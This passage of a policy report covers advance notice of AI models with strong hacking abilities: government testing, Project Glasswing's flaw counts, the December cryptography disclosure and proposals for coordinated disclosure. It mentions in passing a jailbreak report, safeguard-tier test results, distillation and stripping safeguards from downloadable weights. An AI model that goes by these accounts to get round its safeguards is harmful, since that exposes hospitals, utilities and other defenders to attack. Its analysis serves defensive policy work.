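Some developers were already volunteering their models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in May, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the leading developers were doing so. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

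But if CAISI finds that a model can break into hospital networks and only files the report, the hospitals are no better prepared.

The White House said it completed the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, but didn't publish it. The Next Web reports that an official would not say which measures the tests would use, how the government would disclose results or when the framework would take effect. According to De Mooy, the administration had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown.

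OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to Ball and Frazier, Anthropic gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Claw Times reports that around 40 companies and organisations got access, some of them within government. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours.

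Little is publicly known about what American agencies did with their access. The June order gave CISA another 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems. So the government was still organising its response roughly two months after the announcement, when a month's notice would already have run out.

Anthropic's next models were Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off every foreign national's access to them, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for everyone until 1 July. De Mooy points out that customers had no warning that the government could switch off a product they depended on.

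The controls followed a report from Amazon about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The government and the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. One person familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the controls. Since the information came from Amazon, this case doesn't show that Anthropic suffered for giving notice, but it did show other developers that the government could impose controls after a jailbreak report.

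OpenAI, by contrast, gave notice about a month ahead. It previewed GPT-5.6 to officials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June it launched the model to about 20 approved companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback.

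OpenAI had found that the strongest version, Sol, fell short of the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. In its announcement, OpenAI said it limited the launch because of a government request. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process kept the model from defenders who needed it. The restrictions lasted about two weeks.

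### The cryptography notice of December 2026

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested unreleased models that helped uncover mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Neither company could remove the danger by delaying a release, because anyone else with a capable enough model might find the weaknesses too.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. By then the public had spent most of a week trying to make sense of several other messages, many of them about *post-quantum* encryption, new methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

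| Date | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | There is a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, but no practical way to break them |
| 2 December | NSA | Operators of sensitive government systems should move to post-quantum encryption faster; AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | There is no “immediate and widespread threat” |
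| 2 December | Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Everyone should adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible |
| By 3 December | British cybersecurity officials | The undisclosed discovery is real but poses no immediate threat |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's published attack and don't affect the post-quantum standards |

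The messages of 30 November and 2 December were easy to confuse. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's published attack. A reader could have concluded that the agency wanted everyone to move quickly to the standards Anthropic had just weakened. The companies distinguished the two findings three days later. They could probably have done so on 2 December without helping attackers much, since the NSA had already revealed that a discovery existed.

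Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said whether the discovery weakened them or broke them completely. Without these details, people speculated online, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. An unnamed US official said people didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

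Withholding the names of the affected encryption gave attackers less to work with, but it also left organisations unsure what to replace. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company “were briefed on something” and told people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two very common types. If Prince was right, the names stayed secret for less than a week. The attack methods are still secret, and they would help an attacker much more than the names.

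Network operators could follow the NSA's advice without knowing what the flaw was. The agency told organisations to list where they use public-key encryption, identify equipment they can't update and move their web connections to a newer version of the security protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The first notice, from the companies to the government, seems to have worked, because the government understood and acted on it. The companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries, so we don't know how much time the notice gave the NSA. The later notice to the public reached people quickly, but many couldn't tell how worried to be.

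### What agencies can do with early notice

Developers often know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it. Ball and Frazier propose using some of that time for a voluntary test by CAISI, two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered essential services, it would tell CISA. CISA's director could then decide whether a significant cyber incident was likely to happen imminently. If so, the director could use a federal fund to pay for help such as looking for weaknesses in a city's network or checking whether intruders were already inside.

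Ball and Frazier illustrate this with a model released days before the November elections. Local officials with few security staff might face both real attacks and claims that attackers had changed the results. With a few weeks' notice, CISA could check some of their systems and officials could explain what they had done. But the fund depends on a legal finding that harm is imminent, which would be difficult to make before anyone outside the developer has used the model.

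An agency can also reach organisations that a developer has never dealt with. The NSA could address every operator of a sensitive government system at once, and British officials repeated the main advice to their own organisations. People are more likely to believe an agency than a company that might be advertising its model's abilities. Some people had dismissed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a publicity move, and outside tests helped counter that claim.

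Classified knowledge is harder to judge because outsiders can't see it. For example, a developer may find that its model is good at attacking a certain kind of industrial controller, while an agency knows that a foreign group has been gaining access to factories that use those controllers. Neither would know from its own information that the release posed an urgent risk to those factories.

A company can install an existing patch within the order's 30 days, but replacing encryption takes years. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the federal government to replace its own encryption from 2035 to 2030. A developer that discovers a weakness like those announced in December should therefore report it as soon as possible, whatever its release schedule.

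### From notice to licensing

OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6, and the government ended up approving the company's customers. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had created an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. Ball had proposed voluntary testing in May. By late June he was criticising what he called an “informal” licensing regime with no consistent rules (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan).

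The administration rejects this description. The White House said on 7 July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI called its restricted launch voluntary, and Altman described the process as very productive. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that Axios reported a government "green light" on 8 July. It also argues that OpenAI agreed to the restrictions knowing that the government had just forced Anthropic's models offline.

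The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-5.6. A company can volunteer and still have little real choice, and officials who can veto individual customers are doing more than receiving notice. But one case doesn't establish a permanent system, and this one predates the framework.

Developers may give less notice if they expect it to delay their releases. Suppose a developer thinks a notice has a 50% chance of leading to a 14-day delay. It then expects to lose 0.5 × 14 = 7 days of sales each time it tells the government early. A competitor that waits until the last moment to give notice may lose none. Ball and Frazier answer that a developer also has to consider how the public would react if its model enabled attacks that it could have warned about.

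Many supporters of the order want the review to be compulsory. Just Security argues that a voluntary system can't bind a reckless developer or one that later changes its mind. Roll Call reports that Senator Josh Hawley supported the order as a safety measure but wanted Congress to pass his own bill, which would require reviews. The Center for American Progress, one of the sharpest critics of the administration's secrecy, also thinks Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. So the two sides disagree more about whether the government may stop a release without a law and published rules than about whether it should ever stop one. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects on legal grounds that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

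The order does not specify what happens after 30 days. The Brennan Center expects that developers could then legally release the model but would fear the consequences. De Mooy's proposed remedy, which would help even without a new law, is to limit the length of the review. When time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons in writing. Under the draft articles on cross-border hazards, an activity may likewise go ahead after a period of consultation.

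It would also help to separate the notice from the review. A short message to CISA's response staff, giving the release date and the abilities that worry the developer, would let them start preparing. They don't need to decide who may buy the model, so a dispute over that question needn't delay their work.

### Favouritism and punishment

If officials help choose who gets a model early, they can reward friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democrats. Such an administration could also approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials who can keep a developer from earning revenue can extract concessions, including limits on a model's output.

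Anthropic has more reason than most to worry. In February the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The export controls came four months later. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced them, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks afterwards suggest that concern about hacking was at least a large part of the reason. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

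Officials may know which pipeline operator or hospital network is most exposed, so there is good reason to ask them to suggest partners. That doesn't justify keeping the list secret. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organisations had access by August, under unpublished criteria. De Mooy wants public criteria and a right to appeal to another part of government. An attacker would learn little from the criteria, and a company that had been left out could at least see why.

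### Flaws an agency might keep

The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can use software flaws that haven't been made public. In 2017 hackers leaked an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. A few weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world. An agency with a month's exclusive use of a powerful model could look for flaws and keep the most useful ones secret.

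The order answers this only in part. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, and the Treasury leads it. The order makes access to models before release subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, but it doesn't say that officials must report the flaws they find using a model. The December case is mildly reassuring because the NSA urged people to stop using the affected encryption, which should make it harder for both the NSA and hostile states to read what they send. But data already collected would remain exposed if anyone learned to break its encryption.

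If a developer tells the vendor at the same time as the agency, the agency can't prevent a fix by keeping quiet, and the usual disclosure deadline still applies. This doesn't work for encryption standards, which many companies use and no single vendor can repair. For those standards, the developer might tell a second agency whose main job is defence, such as CISA, or a trusted government abroad.

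### Allied governments

A model released in the United States can be used against a hospital in Canada the same day. Yet the order mentions only the federal government's access. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other countries. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred all foreign nationals, which, read literally, would include an ally's security staff.

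Some allies have received early information. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, and British officials could confirm the cryptography discovery by 3 December. Claw Times reports that OpenAI also briefed the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) about GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. The other four countries are the closest American allies, and their access seems to depend on separate arrangements. Countries outside this group use the same software and encryption but may have to wait until the news is public.

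Telling more governments raises the chance of a leak, just as telling more companies about an unpublished flaw does. The US government therefore has a fair reason not to share an attack method with dozens of other governments. The release date and the kind of systems at risk are much less sensitive, and a foreign response team could use them to arrange extra staff.

### Agencies without enough staff

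The agencies that would receive these notices have been losing staff. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, while the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. CAISI had $15 million a year, against the $84 million it needed to carry out the president's AI plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Axios. CAISI's head resigned after three months. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the lack of preparation and expert hiring on officials who had dismissed the risks.

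Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme running now is better than a compulsory one that arrives years late, The Next Web reports. The order also expands a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. The developer can do much of the testing itself, which leaves the agency to check the most important results. In December, a notice from two companies was enough for the NSA to send out useful advice within months, even though its leadership had been through a political purge the year before.

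A small agency given 30 days to examine a model may ask for more time, which the developer will see as another delay. Staff shortages therefore make advance notice more likely to turn into licensing. A developer can reduce the agency's workload by sending its own test results with the notice and stating which systems it thinks are most at risk. The agency can then contact the right people even if it never tests the model.

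## Telling defenders and platforms before an AI release

A security agency can urge hospitals to update their software, but the companies and volunteers who maintain that software have to write the update first. If they hear about an AI model's hacking abilities before its release, they can start looking for the flaws the model would help attackers find. Platforms can use the time too, for example to train moderators before a new video generator comes out.

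### A warning or the model itself

A developer can warn defenders that a capability is coming, or it can let them use the model early. Suppose a small water company controls its pumps with equipment from an outside manufacturer. If the company hears that a model good at attacking such equipment will come out in six weeks, it can disconnect the pumps from the internet, change old passwords and install overdue updates. Early access would be of little use to the water company, which doesn't have the equipment's source code, but the manufacturer has the code and could use the model to find unknown flaws and write patches.

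A warning is very easy to send, and an attacker who reads it learns only roughly what the model can do. But early access to the model gives recipients a hacking tool, so the developer has to vet them and monitor how they use it.

Defenders can also anticipate some of this from published trends. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that this year's hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast like this gives defenders a year to prepare, but a hospital can't use it to decide which systems to fix first.

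### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic publicly warned that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It announced early access to the model at the same time. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners with access, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

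On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered power, water and healthcare, which the first group had not covered well.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards against hacking, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported. The first partners had used the technology for at least nine weeks by then, and the newcomers for a week at most. But if the safeguards work, defenders keep their advantage until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

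### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners mostly searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners for that figure, and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

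There is better information about repairs to open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
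| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports but patched only 12% of the flaws. They had patched 421 by early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so they had added about 200 patches in two months. At that rate they would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458, although some will turn out to be false alarms or too minor to fix.

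Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that fix their own code can go faster. Customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project had led to only 217 fixes. That is too low for the whole project, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. The 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of open-source findings. Anthropic's own total on the same date was 629. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who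 made the count, had already pointed out a similar mismatch in September.

Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* reports that Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, said a 30-day head start might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders to deal with them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise argues that access helps when defenders can also set priorities and repair flaws quickly.

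### How much the model added

Outside reviewers agree that Mythos Preview finds real flaws but disagree about whether it finds them better than earlier models do. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it does not, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check its claims. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model an improvement, mainly because of its performance in simulated multi-step attacks.

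Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses skill at exploiting flaws separately from skill at finding them. It combined about 15 tests of exploiting flaws and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Published reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations also had much more money to spend on searching, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

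Epoch AI thinks defenders gained most from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Volunteers with little spare time need that judgement to be accurate, but Garrity's figures cast some doubt on it. Among open-source flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

By VulnCheck's count in November, attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. Garrity takes this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings of danger. But the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't settle much. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model.

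### Access for individual security teams

Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI lets trusted security professionals use advanced hacking capabilities for defence. The Hacker News (2026) compared Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with OpenAI's efforts.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced in October. Defense Access is for work such as investigating break-ins, Red Team Access adds authorised test attacks, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. Project Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. The Hacker News reports a trial with 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 without program membership, 46 under Defense Access, and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34.

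These programmes save time because the developer checks a security team once, and the team can then use later models as they come out. But a team that gets a model on the day of its public release has no lead time, only a less restricted version than everyone else.

### When HAWK's designers were told

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. They had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and nobody was using it yet. In 60 hours of work, Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

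Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, says the company shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. The designers therefore had four to eight weeks' notice before publication. The US government and some industry partners also received advance copies. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack appeared on NIST's public mailing list. Qtonic Quantum (2026) warns against treating those 17 hours as the time they took to evaluate the attack.

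A few weeks' notice was probably enough, since HAWK's designers had to check one result and had no users to protect. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The university also reports that a person reached similar results later that week. If that person worked independently, the weakness might have become public before a longer embargo ended.

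HAWK's designers heard about the attack only after Anthropic had found it. Dozens of organisations had been using the same model since April, and any of them could have used it to look for an attack on HAWK. The search cost about $100,000, which many of them could afford. The designers of an encryption method may therefore need a warning when outsiders first get a model that is good at mathematics, before anyone has found a particular weakness.

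### Five questions about early access

In a paper published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees propose common rules for early access, which they call Responsible Advanced Access. They compare the present with the early years of software security, when researchers and companies had no agreed way to handle newly discovered flaws. They think developers who choose recipients privately will miss whole industries whose equipment they don't know, create mistrust among those left out, and release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

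The paper asks five questions of any early access scheme. Project Glasswing answered some of them.

| Question | What the paper proposes | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would cause national harm, or who could find important flaws, under public criteria | Anthropic chose; it estimated that a major attack on most of the June group could affect over 100 million people each |
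| What must participants do? | Keep the model secure, test methodically and share lessons | Share lessons as far as they can; the June group also had to meet security requirements |
| How does access widen? | In phases, so that repairs begin first | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
| Who coordinates? | Existing government and industry bodies | Anthropic, after talks with partners and the US government |
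| Who defines the rules? | Clear terms of use, with set consequences for misuse | Anthropic |

The paper only partly answers the last question, because it describes what the rules should contain but not who would write them. It does not rule out officials helping to choose recipients, which would risk favouritism.

Comcast, an internet provider, would have a strong claim to early access under these criteria, and it has taken part in Project Glasswing, according to RSA Conference's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper also suggests that industry councils and a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications could coordinate access. One of its authors, Vaibhav Garg, has led a working group for that committee and co-chairs two committees of the communications industry's council. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and a company outside the industry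 might have found the gaps harder to see. But a regulator should also ask water companies and software volunteers for their views.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing. *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, from the software trade association BSA, proposes a voluntary partnership with government that would give new models to security professionals before wider release.

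### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most 0.1% of that group.

Small utilities, clinics and local governments may be in the most danger. Meserole explains that skilled attackers often ignored them because they weren't worth the effort. When a model does most of the work of an attack, a town's water company becomes worth targeting.

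Anthropic's main reply is that when a large supplier fixes a flaw, it protects everyone who uses its software. This is a good reason to start with suppliers, provided their customers install the update, which a clinic with a ten-year-old scanner may be unable to do.

Since August, Anthropic has also let customers get some of the model's results without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run the model in the background and give the user only a list of suggested patches. An attacker who bought the product could not ask it for a working attack. But the clinic has to be able to afford the product and employ someone who can judge the patches.

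Many volunteer maintainers, by contrast, get more reports than they can read. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanning service that sends them findings no human has checked. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided 19 of the 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Recipients can spend the credits on running its models, which helps with drafting and testing patches, but the credits don't pay for a volunteer to take a day off work to review those patches.

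Foreign operators' access depends partly on the US government. The June expansion included organisations abroad, but the export controls on Anthropic's newest models followed ten days later. A power company in Spain couldn't plan its repairs around access that another government might end overnight, though it could still have acted on a warning.

Early access is also worth money, because a company that has it can fix its weaknesses before its competitors do and tell customers so. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named in April, and two of the others, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Delivering the model's results through security products reaches more defenders, but it brings new business to the firms Anthropic chooses to work with. Public selection criteria would at least let a rejected competitor reapply with a better case. A developer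 could reduce the advantage further by giving every applicant in an industry access on the same day, though having more recipients would increase the risk of a leak.

### What platforms could do with notice

**Code and model hosts.** With advance notice of a strong hacking model, GitHub could watch for fake accounts that offer malicious code and prepare for many more reports of flaws. Hugging Face could check its own systems and decide how to handle copies of the model with the safeguards removed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was a named partner in Project Glasswing, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention GitHub, and Hugging Face was not a named partner. In 2026, the best-documented messages from model testers to the two platforms were about tests that had already gone wrong.

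Cloud providers are the clearest case of platforms with early access. They rent out computers, so they can limit what new customers may do, watch for rented machines that attack others, and repair flaws that affect all their customers at once. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft were all named partners, and they also had a commercial reason to know about the model because participants could use it through their cloud services. Amazon reported that the model helped it find places to strengthen even in heavily tested systems. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

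**Social networks.** A new image or video generator can produce convincing fakes unlike those that existing detection software was trained on. Given a few thousand sample videos and two weeks' notice, a network could retrain its detector, prepare labels and add moderators before an election. The developer would not have to share the model. Project Glasswing is a weak precedent because its partners, including YouTube's owner, Google, received Mythos Preview to secure software. It is unclear how often developers have warned social networks about new generators, or how the networks responded.

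DNA synthesis companies make custom DNA for laboratories and can check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. An AI model could defeat this check by redesigning a harmful sequence so that it no longer resembles the original. Before release, a developer could run test designs through a company's screening software and tell the company which ones got through. The company could then update the software or have a person review more orders. None of the partners Anthropic named in April is a DNA synthesis company, and it is unclear how much warning these companies receive from AI developers.

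### Sharing warnings between AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole heads, is an industry-funded group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before attackers try it on them.

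Some platforms are closely connected to this channel because their owners are members. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and three of the six members are large cloud providers. A warning would still have to get from the people who test models to the people who moderate videos. Hospitals and software volunteers are less closely connected. Meserole wants the industry groups through which banks and utilities already share news of attacks to pass on information about AI models too, and wants clearer guidance on which information competitors may share under antitrust law.

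This arrangement works poorly for biological threats. Developers can tell one another about a dangerous biological capability, but DNA synthesis companies are not members of the Forum, and the industry groups Meserole describes were set up around threats such as cyberattacks. The procedures for software flaws also depend on a vendor being able to write a patch. Nobody can patch a natural virus, so a warning would have to go to several kinds of responder, including DNA companies, laboratories and health agencies. They would need to agree beforehand on who receives it and how much detail is safe to include.

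### Models that anyone can download

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June, it could switch them off because they ran under its control. A developer that publishes the weights can't switch off other people's copies, close an attacker's account, watch for misuse or fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak. Even if Hugging Face deleted the files an hour after publication, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy.

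The weeks before release are defenders' last chance to prepare while the developer can still delay or change its plans. If a cloud company asks for two more weeks to fix a flaw, the developer can agree. After release, defenders have to finish their fixes while attackers use the same model.

Sometimes defenders will get no notice. Meserole describes *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can acquire the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards, and a company that did this against the first developer's terms has little reason to announce its release date. Defenders then have to estimate the date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, other models would match its skill at exploiting flaws by about November 2026. Epoch AI's range would put the date between July 2026 and May 2027. Some of those models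 may be downloadable. A software company that hasn't finished its repairs should plan on having very little time left.

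## Writing, timing and delivering the notice

A developer that wants to warn people about a model needs somewhere to send the warning and has to write it so that someone who has never seen the model can act on it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for receiving such warnings after interviewing 66 experts. A *dual-use capability*, such as skill at finding software flaws, could do serious harm but may also help defenders. The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

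### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

*Finders* are the first to discover what a model can do. They include the developer's testers, outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers. They report to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which passes the important reports to *defenders*, the proposal's name for responders. Defenders would belong to working groups, one for each kind of danger, so the coordinator could alert a whole group at once.

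O’Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that is good at hacking:

1. Partway through training, the developer's tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
2. The developer tells the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats.
4. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile the developer guards the model against theft and limits its release.
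5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several industries so that people can patch them.
6. A year later, a hostile country has an equally capable model and attacks American infrastructure, with little effect.

The system gains time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. The scenario's assumption of a year now looks optimistic. Four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities. The gap between these two leading developers was much shorter than a year, though this doesn't show how quickly a hostile country could catch up. The scenario also assumes that people patch the flaws in time. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

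### What exists in 2026

O’Brien and colleagues found four gaps in the American arrangements of 2024. None has fully closed.

| Gap | What was missing in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Government and outside testers see some models before release, but without mandatory federal standards |
| Reporting | A clear place to report, and protection against leaks and legal trouble | A voluntary federal framework for models that are good at hacking, with a secret threshold |
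| Coordination | An office with the task and the staff to pass reports on | A clearinghouse for software flaws, but not for capabilities |
| Defence | Clear responsibility for each kind of danger | CISA is missing from the White House's AI task force |

Outside finders already test AI models. The research group METR, for example, evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 (quoted in Zvi, *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*). But in October two senators were still asking the administration to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

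In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. In a letter of 17 November, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring together AI developers, infrastructure operators, CISA and other agencies. Bringing them together would be a start on the working groups that O'Brien and colleagues proposed two years earlier.

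The closest thing to a coordinator is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July under the June executive order. It takes reports of software flaws, so a developer whose model has just become much better at hacking but hasn't yet found a particular flaw has nothing to report to it.

Gold Eagle may also be too slow for event notices. Reports reach it through a system run by the CERT Coordination Center. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability reporting, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months to be read, which would be too late for a test planned for next Monday.

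An office for capability reports would have far fewer messages to read. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. At the upper end, each person would handle a little more than one report a week.

### What the notice should contain

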